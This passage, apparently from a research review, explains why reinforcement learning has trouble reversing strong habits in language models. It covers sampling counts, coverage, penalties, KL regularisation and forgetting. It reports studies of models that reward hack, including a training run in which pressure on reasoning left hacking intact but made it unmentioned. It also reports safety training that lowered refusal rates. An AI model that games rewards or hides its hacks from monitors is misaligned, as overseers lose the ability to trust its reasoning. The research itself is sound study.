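The number of successful groups also explains the poor results with large groups. With groups of 256, the usual budget covers only 400 problems, and only about 20 of those have a changed lock, so the run can't produce many more than 20 successful groups, even if some contain dozens of wins. Only 1 of 10 such runs learned to switch. When the researchers showed the same 400 problems eight times each, which also multiplied the number of attempts by eight, all 10 runs learned to switch.

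Repeating problems helped even when the number of groups stayed the same. With groups of 4, all 10 runs succeeded when the model saw a smaller set of problems 32 times each, compared with 6 of 10 when it saw every problem in the full set once. This is probably because the chance of success on a problem rises as the model practises it. The count doesn't include that rise because it uses the chance before training.

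More attempts also made it possible to reverse a habit that had looked irreversible. Every run had failed when the wanted behaviour appeared once in 232 attempts, but the researchers then tried four and eight times the original number of attempts. They predicted from the count that 15.1 of the 20 runs would learn to switch, and 15 did. For a switch ten times rarer, they estimate that half of the runs would succeed with about 40 times the original number of attempts.

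The researchers then varied the training setup in twelve ways, including different learning rates, a strong KL penalty and model sizes from 1.3 million to 85 million parameters. In every setting, the number of successful groups predicted the outcome better than the number of successful attempts or distinct problems. However, the number of groups required was two to three times higher with a lower learning rate or with plain gradient descent instead of Adam, and about one and a half times higher with the KL penalty.

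Dividing advantages by the group's spread also raised the requirement by about half, although in the two-answer model this division speeds up learning of rare answers. The requirement may have risen because the division also enlarges the updates from games with ordinary locks, which reinforce the key.

The table shows what the count would imply for a habit with the same starting probability on every prompt. The last column assumes that 35 successful groups are enough for even odds.

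| Starting probability | Groups of 16 with a success | Groups of 64 with a success | Responses needed for 35 successful groups of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 14.9% | 47.4% | about 3,800 |
| 0.001 | 1.6% | 6.2% | about 35,000 |
| 0.0001 | 0.16% | 0.64% | about 350,000 |
| 0.000001 | 0.0016% | 0.0064% | about 35 million |

The figure of 35 comes from tiny models in one puzzle world and will differ elsewhere. Even there, the researchers could not predict the requirement for new model sizes or for learning rates below those they had fitted. They also tested only GRPO. They wanted to repeat the experiment on OLMo-3-7B, an open model with ordinary pretraining, but it won only 60% of the games with normal locks, mostly because it gave invalid commands. The exact values in the last column are therefore less useful than the trend, which is that a behaviour ten times rarer takes about ten times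 as many responses.

### Coverage

Theorists study the same obstacle as a problem of coverage, meaning how much probability the starting model gives to good responses. In *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025) measure it with a coverage coefficient, the largest factor by which the best policy under a KL penalty raises any response's probability above its value in the starting model. In the two-answer model with a weak penalty, the best policy almost always gives the wanted answer, so the coefficient is about 1/p. This is roughly the number of responses one would have to sample from the starting model to get a good one.

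The paper proves that, in the worst case, any algorithm that gets its responses by sampling from the model must draw at least about this many, unless it scores at least an eighth of all possible responses. The KL penalty caps this number, because a strong penalty keeps the best policy close to the starting model.

The proof uses a single good response that the starting model rarely gives. An algorithm can keep sampling until the response appears, or it can try different weights to find some that make the response likely. But the earlier samples don't indicate which weights to try, and the number of possibilities grows exponentially with the number of adjustable parameters, so clever exploration doesn't remove the limit.

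It can, however, reduce the number of responses that someone has to score. Foster and colleagues describe an algorithm that samples many responses but requests rewards only for those whose scores would add information. The number of rewards it needs does not grow with the coverage coefficient, which would matter to a developer who pays people to judge responses. The result assumes that differences in reward depend linearly on known features of the responses, which is a strong simplification. The lower limit doesn't apply to a developer who writes the wanted response directly, as in supervised finetuning.

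Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026), in *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, found a similar dependence on the starting probability for models with fixed features and one correct response per prompt. When the correct response has probability α, the number of rewards a policy gradient needs grows in proportion to 1/α. This becomes prohibitive for long responses that the model can only guess. For example, a model guessing ten tokens in a row, with ten options for each, has one chance in 10 billion of getting them all right. If it could check each token before guessing the next, it would need about 100 guesses on average. They prove that rewarding individual steps can similarly avoid exponential growth with response length.

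Coverage comes from pretraining, but the usual measure of pretraining quality does not track it well. In *The Coverage Principle*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) measure gaps in coverage by how often a good response is at least N times less likely under the model than under the data it learned from. They prove that this frequency determines the success of best-of-N sampling, in which a developer draws N responses and keeps the best one. For GRPO, they say only that some form of coverage is thought to be necessary.

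The pretraining loss averages over all the data, so it can improve while some rare but useful responses become less likely. In experiments on a graph-reasoning task, the models' match to the training data kept improving, but their coverage of such responses sometimes got worse. A lower pretraining loss therefore doesn't necessarily make a model's habits easier to reverse.

A model that starts with good coverage may also lose it during reinforcement learning. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, define coverage as the expected number of samples needed to get one of the best responses, averaged over prompts. A few very hard prompts can dominate this average. If 999 prompts need two samples each and one needs a million, the average is about 1,000.

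They then constructed a single-prompt example in which the starting model gives the best response at least one time in six. A plain policy gradient still reduces the probability of that response to an exponentially small value before it recovers, while the average reward rises throughout. The gradients are exact, so unlucky sampling is not the cause of the drop. Adding a KL penalty towards the starting model does not prevent it.

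This is a worst case, but it resembles the example in which a model learns to hedge before it learns to correct the user. In both, a response that is better than the habit, but not the wanted one, becomes more likely first. Counting how often the starting model produces the wanted behaviour can therefore overestimate how easily it will be learned, although it led to an underestimate when the puzzle models practised the same problems repeatedly.

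### Successes that do not lead to learning

A model does not always learn to solve a problem even when it samples correct answers during training. Chen, He and Zhao (2026), in *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models*, trained three models on mathematics problems with GRPO and tracked the problems that each model initially solved less than 10% of the time. They called a problem unlearnable if the model found a correct answer at least once during training but still solved it less than 10% of the time at the end. To reduce the effect of chance, they trained each model three times and counted a problem as learnable or unlearnable only if all three runs gave the same result.

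| Share of each model's hard problems | Qwen2.5-0.5B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learnable | 25.6% | 14.2% | 31.6% |
| Unlearnable | 30.2% | 16.7% | 21.9% |
| No correct answer in at least one run | 23.5% | 47.2% | 37.7% |

The last row shows the sampling obstacle in ordinary training. It accounts for almost half of the hard problems for the largest Qwen model. But there are about as many unlearnable problems as learnable ones, and a shortage of successes does not seem to explain the unlearnable ones.

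The researchers tested that explanation in several ways. They sampled extra responses and reused old correct ones so that each problem always contributed one correct and seven incorrect responses to an update, but the gap between learnable and unlearnable problems remained. They also trained the 0.5-billion-parameter model on the unlearnable problems alone, with groups of 64, and its reward hardly improved. Loosening PPO's clipping or removing the KL penalty did not help either.

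Supervised finetuning on correct solutions from a larger model also failed on these problems, although it worked on the others, so the difficulty is not specific to reinforcement learning. By contrast, supervised finetuning easily reverses the strong habits in the two-answer model.

Chen, He and Zhao looked for a cause in the gradients from correct responses. For easy problems, these gradients pointed in similar directions, so learning one problem helped with the others. For unlearnable problems, the gradients had little in common with those from any other problem, including other unlearnable ones. The models' reasoning on these problems was also worse. In one response, a model made several errors in finding the volume of a region but still got the right answer. Rewarding such a response reinforces reasoning that succeeded by luck and does not work on other problems.

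The researchers conclude that the models represent these problems badly and that reinforcement learning has trouble fixing this. Adding similar problems or simpler subproblems to the training set helped little. Further pretraining on 20 billion tokens made the gradients of hard problems more similar to those of other problems, but the researchers did not test whether the models could then learn the hard problems. All of this evidence comes from mathematics and from models with at most 3 billion parameters, and some of the problems may have been too hard for these models.

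These results fit the puzzle experiments, where every success strengthened the same general rule, so successes on different obstacles added up. On the unlearnable problems, each success taught the model something that applied almost nowhere else. Many habits seem closer to the puzzle. For example, a model that agrees with users' mistakes has often learned the correct facts and only needs to state them. But a model that can't detect a mistake may still earn a reward by contradicting the user at random, so counting rewarded responses would overstate how often the wanted behaviour appears.

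## Where does the probability go when a habit is punished?

A developer can penalise a habit to reverse it, and the model will produce plenty of samples to penalise. But a penalty does not specify what the model should do instead. Most of the probability that the habit loses goes to whatever response was already the next most likely. A penalty may be enough if that response is the wanted behaviour, but if it is a close variant of the habit, the penalty can make the wanted behaviour even harder to learn.

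### What a penalty does to the other answers

Suppose a user makes a mistake and the model has three possible answers. It agrees 94% of the time, which is the habit. It agrees with a mild reservation 5% of the time, and it corrects the user, as the developer wants, 1% of the time. Each answer has its own logit.

A penalty lowers ln π(H), the log-probability of the habit H. The derivative of ln π(H) is 1 − π(H) with respect to the habit's own logit and −π(k) with respect to the logit of any other answer k. A penalty moves the logits the opposite way, so a step of size s changes them as follows:

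- agreeing: −s × (1 − 0.94) = −0.06s
- agreeing with a reservation: +0.05s
- correcting the user: +0.01s

The logit of every other answer therefore rises in proportion to that answer's current probability. The variant is five times as likely as the correction, so its logit rises five times as much. If both logits rose by the same amount, the ratio between the two probabilities would stay the same. Because the variant's logit rises faster, the ratio grows with every step.

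The table shows this process as the developer keeps penalising only the habit. The last column gives the probability the wanted answer would get if the two unpenalised answers shared the freed probability in their original ratio of five to one.

| Habit | Variant | Wanted answer | Wanted answer if the ratio stayed at 5 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 94% | 5% | 1% | 1% |
| 50% | 47.1% | 2.9% | 8.3% |
| 10% | 88.1% | 1.9% | 15% |
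| 1% | 98.4% | 0.6% | 16.5% |

The probability of the wanted answer rises slightly at first, then falls. By the time the habit's probability is down to 1%, the wanted answer is less likely than when training began.

Penalising the habit is equivalent to rewarding every other answer equally. Adding a constant to all rewards leaves the expected gradient unchanged, so a reward of −1 for the habit and 0 for the other answers has the same effect as 0 for the habit and 1 for the others. The expected gradient on the wanted answer's logit is 0.0094 with this penalty, and almost the same, 0.0099, if the developer instead rewards only the wanted answer. But the penalty also raises the logit of the variant, the wanted answer's main competitor, with an expected gradient of +0.047, compared with −0.0005 when only the wanted answer is rewarded. In GRPO, the penalty has no effect in groups where every response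 is the habit.

### The three-answer example

This diversion can happen even when the reward function scores the wanted answer above the variant. Mei, Xiao and colleagues gave an example with the same starting probabilities in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020). Applied to the case above, agreeing gets a reward of 0.1, agreeing with a reservation gets 0.9 and correcting the user gets 1.0. They used a step size of 0.4 and exact gradients, so sampling played no part.

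The average reward at the start is 0.149, so the advantage is 0.851 for the wanted answer, 0.751 for the variant and −0.049 for the habit. The gradient on each logit is the advantage times the answer's probability. This product is 0.009 for the wanted answer and 0.038 for the variant, so the variant's logit rises faster even though its reward is lower.

If we follow the updates through, the probability of the habit falls to about half within 40 iterations, while that of the wanted answer rises to about 3%. The variant then takes over. By iteration 180 the average reward is about 0.89, and a developer watching it would think the run had nearly finished. Meanwhile, the probability of the wanted answer falls to about 0.4% around iteration 2,000 before it starts to recover. Mei and colleagues found that the policy needed more than 7,000 iterations to escape from the variant.

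They then swapped the two small probabilities, so the wanted answer started at 5% and the variant at 1%. The habit still started at 94%, and the rewards didn't change. After 100 iterations the policy was already close to the best one. A developer therefore can't predict much about how long the reversal will take from the strength of the habit, unless they also know which answer is second most likely.

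The small difference between the variant's reward of 0.9 and the wanted answer's 1.0 also contributes to the problem. If the variant earned only 0.1, like the habit, the wanted answer would reach 50% in fewer than 200 iterations from the worse starting point. The earlier example of a model learning to hedge instead of correcting the user has the same structure.

### Why the policy stays near the wrong answer

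Mei and Osband (2026), in *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape*, call the mechanism self-trapping. Once the variant has nearly all the probability, its advantage is multiplied by a number close to 1, while the wanted answer's advantage is multiplied by a number close to 0. The variant's advantage is small, but as long as the remnants of the old habit keep the average reward below 0.9, it stays positive and the variant's logit keeps rising.

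In the three-answer example, the variant's logit then rises at about 0.8 times the habit's probability minus 0.1 times the wanted answer's probability. The wanted answer's logit rises at about 0.1 times its own probability. Comparing the two rates shows that the wanted answer gains on the variant only when it is at least four times as likely as the habit. Near the variant, the general condition is

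wanted probability / habit probability ≥ (variant's reward − habit's reward) / (2 × (wanted reward − variant's reward))

The required ratio rises from 0.4 to 4 to 44.5 as the variant's reward rises from 0.5 to 0.9 to 0.99. Delays are therefore longest when the reward function gives a slightly softened habit almost as much reward as the wanted behaviour.

The delay does end, because Mei and colleagues proved that a policy gradient with exact gradients always reaches the best answer in this setting. They also proved that the shortfall in reward after t iterations is at most 1/(c²t), where c is the lowest probability that the best answer has at any point in training. With c at 0.4%, 1/c² is more than 60,000, so the guarantee is weak for any run of ordinary length. An entropy bonus, which is an extra reward for spreading probability over many answers, speeds up convergence but leads to a different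 final policy, as they also showed. With a bonus of weight 0.1, the best policy in the three-answer example still gives the variant 27% of the time.

For a single prompt, the time to escape is roughly inversely proportional to the wanted answer's probability, and so exponential in the gap between the logits. Training can be far slower when a task consists of many linked decisions. *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2021) demonstrates this with a chain of situations, each with at most three possible actions, in which an action's value depends on what the policy does elsewhere in the chain. The policy starts uniform and the gradients are exact, so neither a strong habit nor unlucky sampling causes the slowness.

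In this chain, learning the right action in a situation takes at least roughly the time needed two situations earlier, raised to the power 1.5. Ignoring constants, if one situation takes 1,000 iterations, the situations two, four and six places later take at least about 32,000, 5.6 million and 13 billion. The total grows faster than exponentially with the effective horizon, which is the number of steps over which rewards matter.

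A language model also makes a long series of linked decisions, one for each token, but nobody has shown that ordinary tasks resemble this chain, which Li and colleagues designed to be as hard as possible. They point out that the natural policy gradient avoids the problem because it corrects for the way softmax shrinks the updates of rare actions. PPO was developed from that method, but the version developers use on language models only loosely approximates it.

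### A gradient that ignores rare failures

If the remnants of the habit keep the policy trapped, an algorithm could simply give them less weight. This is the idea behind the Delightful policy gradient, which Osband introduced in 2026. It multiplies each response's contribution to the gradient by

σ(advantage × surprisal / temperature)

where surprisal is −ln π(y), and σ is the function 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which rises from 0 to 1. A rare response with a good reward gets a weight near 1 and a rare response with a bad reward gets a weight near 0. Common responses get about one half whether they are good or bad. For example, when the old habit in the three-answer example has fallen to 1%, its advantage is about −0.79 and its surprisal 4.6, so at a temperature of 1 its weight is only about 0.03. It then hardly props up the variant.

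At a temperature of zero, the algorithm discards every response with a below-average reward. For this version, Mei and Osband proved that the policy either makes the best answer as likely as the favoured one, or at least leaves the neighbourhood of the favoured one, within a time of

(4K / (Δε)) × ln(favoured answer's probability / best answer's probability)

K is the number of answers, Δ is the difference in reward between the best answer and the favoured one, and ε is the total probability of all answers except the favoured one.

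The factor 1/ε limits how much the logarithm helps. If a model gives its habit 99.9% of the time, ε is 0.001 and the bound is large however the remaining probability is divided. The two-answer model has no third answer to slow learning, so discarding failures brings no benefit there. The gap between the logits closes slightly more slowly, at a rate of 2p(1−p)² instead of 2p(1−p). The method removes the delay that worse answers cause, but it can't compensate for the wanted answer being rare at the start.

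In simulations, the Delightful gradient worked well on the problem it was designed for. Mei and Osband gave three answers rewards of 1, 1 − Δ and 0, started the policy with 94% of its probability on the middle one, and reduced Δ from 0.5 to 0.01. The plain gradient's time to escape the middle answer grew faster than 1/Δ, while the Delightful gradient's grew roughly in proportion to 1/Δ.

Another experiment tested reversal directly on a small neural network. The network was first trained for between 1 and 10,000 steps to give the same wrong digit for every image of a handwritten number, then for 10,000 steps with a reward for correct answers. With the plain gradient, the final error was higher the longer the network had been trained on the wrong answer, while with the Delightful gradient it was about the same in every case. Recognising digits is far simpler than anything a language model does,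 but the experiment does test a real habit in a network with shared weights.

Mei and Osband also found a case where ignoring failures does harm. A policy has one adjustable weight, which sets the probability p of taking an action in two equally common situations. The action earns +10 in one and −100 in the other, and not taking it earns 0. The average reward is −45p, so the best policy never takes the action, and the plain gradient reaches that policy. The zero-temperature version discards the −100 because it is below average, and settles at p = 1/11, so it still takes a very harmful action about 9% of the time. At a temperature of 1, it settles at about 12%.

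A language model shares nearly all its weights across prompts, so one tendency can affect its responses to many of them. A tendency to comply with requests, for instance, may be mildly useful on most prompts and very harmful on a few. Penalties on the harmful prompts provide information that rewards on the others do not.

### Penalties on responses the model would not have given

When a developer penalises an already rare response instead of the habit, the habit becomes more likely. Suppose the model in the first example also has a rude answer with a probability of 0.1%, and the developer penalises that answer. The other logits again rise in proportion to their probabilities, so the logit for agreeing with the user rises about 94 times as much as the logit for correcting the user.

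In *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, Ren and Sutherland (2024) studied direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of written responses, raising the probability of the preferred one relative to the rejected one. The pairs often come from a fixed dataset, so the rejected response may be one that the model would almost never write. In their experiments, the probabilities of both responses fell as training went on, and the probability moved to the responses that the model was already most likely to write. They call this the squeezing effect. It was weaker when they first trained the model on both responses by supervised finetuning, because this made the rejected responses more probable.

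Ordinary reinforcement learning is less exposed to this. It penalises only responses the model has just sampled, so a response with a probability of 0.1% can be penalised only about once in a thousand samples. Individual tokens are more exposed, because a long response usually contains some unlikely ones. If the response fails, the penalty on each of these tokens pushes probability towards the most likely token at that position.

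In a real network, different responses share weights, so the probability may also go somewhere that the simple formula does not predict. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) studied likelihood displacement, in which preference training lowers the probability of the preferred response. In one case, training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" sharply raised the probability of "Yes". The model represents "No" and "Never" so similarly that the push towards one and the push away from the other largely cancel, and what remains can favour a token with a quite different meaning.

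They found the same effect in safety training. They used DPO to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a chat model from Meta, to refuse unsafe requests, using pairs of its own responses. The model already refused most of the time, so many pairs consisted of two refusals. Training lowered the probability of refusals in general, not just the rejected ones, and harmful answers became more likely. The refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Leaving out the pairs whose two responses had the most similar internal representations largely prevented this. DPO differs from reinforcement learning on fresh samples, so the size of the drop may not carry over, but both methods update weights shared across responses, which is what caused the drop.

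Shared weights can also concentrate probability when no single response causes it. *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (Tomihari, 2026) finds that when a model's internal features vary little between inputs, reinforcement learning can systematically raise the model's confidence. This is one possible explanation for why models give less varied responses after such training.

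Penalties also affect traits the developer did not intend to score. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) trained a simple table of answer probabilities with GRPO and varied how closely a trait of the answers was correlated with their quality. Traits correlated with high reward became more common, and those correlated with low reward became rarer. If a model's agreeable responses are also its polite ones, a penalty for agreeing may therefore make it less polite. A trait that none of the answers had did not change, because rewards and penalties could not select for it.

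### When penalties are enough

Penalties can nevertheless work surprisingly well on their own. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) trained some models on mathematics problems only by rewarding correct responses, and others only by penalising wrong ones. They measured pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct, for k up to 256.

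Training only on wrong responses improved on the starting model at every k (the number of attempts allowed), and it often matched or beat PPO and GRPO. Training only on correct responses raised the success rate for a single attempt but lowered it for large k, because the model concentrated on the solutions it had already found. Models trained on both kinds of response did better when the researchers gave the rewards for correct ones less weight than usual.

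Their explanation relies on the same property of softmax that causes the trouble in the three-answer example. A penalty on a wrong token moves probability to the alternatives according to the probabilities the model already gives them. In mathematics, a capable model's alternatives are often good, so it helps to remove an error and otherwise leave the model's preferences alone. The updates also stop once the errors disappear, which limits how far training can narrow the policy.

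Both sets of findings are consistent with the table at the start of this section. If the wanted answer starts at 5% and the variant at 1%, their columns swap. Penalising the habit until it falls to 10% then raises the wanted answer to 88%, even though that answer is never rewarded. A penalty amplifies the model's second choice. For a mathematics problem that the model can already sometimes solve, the second choice may well be right, but for a strong habit it is more likely to be a milder form of the same habit. Zhu and colleagues tested reasoning, where the starting models already had a fair chance of success, so their results do not show that penalties can bring out a behaviour the model almost never produces.

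Before training, a developer can estimate where a penalty would send the probability by sampling responses, removing those that show the habit, and looking at what remains. Shared weights can make this estimate wrong, as in the "Yes" example.

### Training pressure on written reasoning

The reward function may also be unable to detect a milder form of a habit. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run, not part of any production model, that put direct training pressure on the model's written reasoning. A model under this pressure can give up reward hacks (ways of getting a high score without doing the task properly) or keep using them without writing about them.

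This model kept hacking, but hacking-related terms became 61% less frequent in its reasoning, and the share of unmentioned hacks rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Unmentioned hacks were already fairly common at the start of training, like the 5% answer in the three-answer example.

Hacks did not become rarer during the run, even though hacking-related terms fell by 61%. Features of the solutions that indicate reward hacking became 26% more common. If the number of hacks rose by the same proportion, silent hacks became about four times as common, while hacks that the model mentioned fell by only about 10%.

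Google also looked at a comparable run in which the reasoning was hidden from the process that assigned rewards. In that run, the model kept mentioning its hacks about as often as before, which suggests that the pressure on the reasoning caused the silence.

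## Why does reinforcement learning keep a model close to its pretrained distribution?

Reinforcement learning keeps a model close to its starting distribution partly because many developers penalise movement away from it, and partly because the model learns only from responses it already produces. A strong enough penalty makes a reversal impossible, but developers can weaken or omit it. Even without the penalty, learning from the model's own responses favours rewarded behaviours that were already common.

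### The best policy under a KL penalty

A KL penalty subtracts β × KL(π‖π₀) from the expected reward, where π is the current policy, π₀ is the starting policy, and β sets the penalty's strength. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(π‖π₀), is the average of ln(π(y)/π₀(y)) over responses y sampled from π. It is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as the model gives more responses that it rarely gave at the start.

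The policy that maximises the penalised reward is

π*(y) = π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. To see why, rearrange the formula to give the reward, r(y) = β ln(π*(y)/π₀(y)) + β ln Z, and put this into the penalised reward. The terms in π₀ cancel, which leaves

penalised reward = β ln Z − β × KL(π‖π*)

The first term doesn't depend on π, and the divergence is never negative, so the maximum is at π = π*.

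The result still depends on the starting probability. If the rewards of two answers differ by 1, the logit gap between them can move by exactly 1/β, where β is the weight of the KL penalty. Bringing a habit that starts at 99.9% down to even odds takes a move of about 6.9.

| β | Movement of the logit gap | Final probability of the wanted answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 95.7% |
| 0.2 | 5 | 12.9% |
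| 0.5 | 2 | 0.7% |

The habit therefore reverses only if β is below about 0.145. If the wanted answer started at one in a million, the limit would be about 0.072. Making the answer a thousand times rarer halves the limit but multiplies the number of responses a developer must sample by about a thousand.

The penalty also does little at the start of training, when a reversal is slowest. In the two-answer model, it effectively reduces the reward gap from 1 to 1 − β × (movement of the logit gap so far), and this movement is zero at first.

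A KL penalty is a much greater obstacle when the reward gap between the wanted behaviour and the habit is small relative to β. With a gap of 1 and β = 0.04, the best policy gives the wanted answer more often than the habitual one, even if the wanted answer started at a probability of one in 70 billion. With a gap of 0.1 and the same β, a wanted answer that started at 0.1% ends at only 1.2%.

A developer can also keep a strong penalty and periodically replace π₀ with the latest policy. Huang and colleagues proved that this can prevent the collapse in coverage that they found with a fixed starting policy. At β = 0.5, each stage can move the logit gap by 2, so four stages would raise the wanted answer's probability from 0.1% to about 75%.

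### What current training runs do about the penalty

Many current training runs leave out the penalty. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) notes that DAPO, a variant of GRPO, removes it. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a family of open models, also describes training without it. The divergence of the 7-billion-parameter reasoning model grew gradually while its reward rose steadily. *Aryabhata 2* (2026), a model for science and mathematics questions, was trained without the penalty because the two GPUs used did not have enough memory to also hold a copy of the starting model.

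A strong KL penalty can also reduce what a model learns. In *PrAg-PO* (2026), adding a penalty with β = 0.04 to GRPO delayed a collapse in training on mathematics problems, but accuracy was much lower than with the paper's own method, which varies the prompts.

Other developers still need the penalty for stability. In *Ring-Zero* (2026), which describes reinforcement learning on a trillion-parameter model, training failed catastrophically without the penalty and stayed stable with it. But a penalty does not guarantee stability. *Is the Importance Ratio Necessary for Stable Reinforcement Learning in LLMs?* (2026) reports a run in which the reward fell to zero around step 900 despite a penalty, although the researchers tried only one value of β in that comparison.

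The penalty's effect depends on both β and how the program estimates the divergence from samples. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) compared several ways of estimating it. One gave the best results on both familiar and unfamiliar tasks, while another led to partial or complete collapse at every β tested. The formula for π* describes an exactly computed penalty, so it is only a guide to what happens in practice.

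### Staying close without a penalty

Reinforcement learning can keep a model close to its starting point even without a KL penalty. Shenfeld and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct, a 3-billion-parameter chat model, on mathematics, science questions and tool use, and trained a 7-billion-parameter robot model to pick up a can. They trained some copies of each model with reinforcement learning, rewarding only success, and others with supervised finetuning. They tried many settings for each method so they could compare copies that had learned the new task equally well.

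The copies trained by reinforcement learning kept almost all of their earlier performance on unrelated tasks. With supervised finetuning, copies that did better on the new task had usually lost more on the unrelated ones, especially when the new task was mathematics. The researchers also compared how the models internally represented random Wikipedia paragraphs. On a scale where 1 means no change from the starting model, the score was 0.94 after reinforcement learning and 0.56 after supervised finetuning.

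To find out what predicts this forgetting, they trained a small network to tell whether a handwritten digit is even or odd. The network answered with a digit, and any digit of the right parity counted as correct, so many different policies could solve the task perfectly. They measured forgetting on a separate task, classifying pictures of clothing.

The best predictor of forgetting was KL(π₀‖π), measured on the new task's inputs. This version of the divergence averages over the starting model's responses, so it is large when the trained model has almost stopped giving them. It explained 96% of the variation in the small network and 71% in the language models. Measures of how far the weights had moved explained only 34% to 58% in the small network.

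The researchers then worked out which correct labels would move the small network least from its starting policy. Supervised finetuning on these labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. The advantage of reinforcement learning therefore seems to come from the policy it reaches, and another method can reach a similar policy given suitable examples.

Another experiment tested whether the advantage came from penalising wrong responses or from training on the model's own responses. On the science questions, a method that rewarded the model's own correct responses and ignored its wrong ones caused about as little forgetting as GRPO. A method that used both good and bad examples from other sources behaved like supervised finetuning.

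Shenfeld and colleagues explain this by considering what happens when responses are sampled from a model and only the successful ones are kept. The kept responses have the same relative frequencies as before, and their distribution has the smallest KL divergence from the original model, KL(π‖π₀), of all distributions that always succeed. The researchers proved that a policy gradient with rewards of 0 and 1 reaches the closest successful policy if each update fits the model almost completely to its own successful responses and the possible policies form an exponential family. They acknowledge that neural networks do not generally meet the exponential-family condition.

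### Old skills and old habits

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, found the same difference between the two methods in four Llama and Qwen models. They trained each model on one task and measured how much its average accuracy fell on the others, which included two tests of safety behaviour. The table gives their results for the two larger models in percentage points. A negative loss means the model improved on the other tasks.

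| Model and new task | Gain, supervised finetuning | Loss elsewhere | Gain, GRPO | Loss elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, following instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, general knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, arithmetic puzzles | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, following instructions | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, general knowledge | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
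| Qwen 2.5 7B, arithmetic puzzles | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

These GRPO runs used a KL penalty with β = 0.05, but removing it made little difference except when Llama models learned to follow instructions. Supervised finetuning on correct responses from the starting model still caused severe forgetting, but finetuning on new responses collected from the current model at the start of each pass through the data caused little or none. Using responses from a recent version of the model therefore seems to matter, but they need not be new at every step.

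The two papers disagree about how well KL divergence predicts forgetting. Chen and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.52 between KL divergence and forgetting in their two smaller models. In some cases, a model that had moved further from its starting distribution had forgotten less.

*Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that KL penalties can help a model keep its skills in an earlier domain, but sometimes reduce how much it learns in the new one.

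Reinforcement learning preserves a model's old habits for the same reason it preserves its old skills. Training on the model's own responses changes how often it gives them, whether or not they are useful. If the reward function does not score a habit, and the habit does not affect success on the task, the successful policy closest to the starting model keeps it.

Reinforcement learning can still reverse a habit. If only the wanted answer earns a reward on a prompt, every policy that always succeeds has reversed the habit on that prompt, including the one closest to the pretrained model. The preference for nearby policies has more influence on prompts outside the training set. For example, a model that learns to correct mistakes in arithmetic might still agree with mistakes in history, because it can learn the first without changing the second.

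Reinforcement learning may also protect a model's other skills less when it reverses a behaviour. In a simulation by Chen and colleagues, the starting policy had one component for old knowledge and another for the new task. Reinforcement learning mostly moved the second component and left the first intact, but it began to damage the first when the new target was further away. Training towards a behaviour that the model almost never produces at the start may resemble this case, but the simulation used simple bell curves and did not test a language model.

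### Why the likelier of two equally rewarded behaviours gains

An ordinary policy gradient does not preserve the relative frequencies of successful responses, whereas the successful policy closest to the pretrained model would. If two behaviours earn the same reward, the one that starts out more probable usually increases its lead over the other. Researchers call this a rich-get-richer effect.

The proof is short for a policy with a separate logit for each behaviour and exact gradients. Let a and b be two behaviours that both earn the highest reward, r*, and let R be the policy's current average reward. The gradient raises each logit at a rate equal to the behaviour's probability times its advantage. The logarithm of the ratio π(a)/π(b) is the difference between the two logits, so

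rate of change of ln(π(a)/π(b)) = (r* − R) × (π(a) − π(b))

The first factor is positive as long as the policy still gives any lower-reward response. The second is positive if a starts out more probable than b. The ratio therefore rises, which keeps a more probable than b, so the ratio continues to rise.

*Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues, 2026) contains the first known proof of this result. It also shows that the natural policy gradient keeps the ratio constant, so the effect comes from the way an ordinary gradient changes softmax logits, not from the reward.

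The effect can be large. In the earlier three-answer example with a penalised habit, the closest policy that never agrees outright would correct the user about 17% of the time, but the plain policy gradient left corrections at 0.6%.

The three-answer example also shows a limit of the theorem by Shenfeld and colleagues. The possible policies in the example do form an exponential family, but each small gradient step only partly fits the model to its successful responses. Their experiments still show that reinforcement learning moves a model less than ordinary supervised finetuning does, but not that it reaches the closest successful policy.

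### When the model learns the likelier behaviour first

Geodesic, an AI safety research group, used a toy model in 2026 to study what happens when the more likely behaviour earns a lower reward. The model can fail at a task, try to complete it faithfully, or use a hack that earns the reward without completing it. Failure earns 0, a faithful attempt earns 0.8 on average because it succeeds 80% of the time, and the hack always earns 1.

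If faithful attempts and hacks start out equally likely, the policy moves towards hacking. If hacks start out rare enough, the policy first learns to complete the task faithfully. For example, suppose the model fails 90% of the time, makes a faithful attempt 9% of the time and hacks 1% of the time. The average reward is 0.082. Each behaviour's logit initially rises in proportion to its probability multiplied by its advantage, so the logit for faithful attempts rises about seven times as fast as the logit for hacking.

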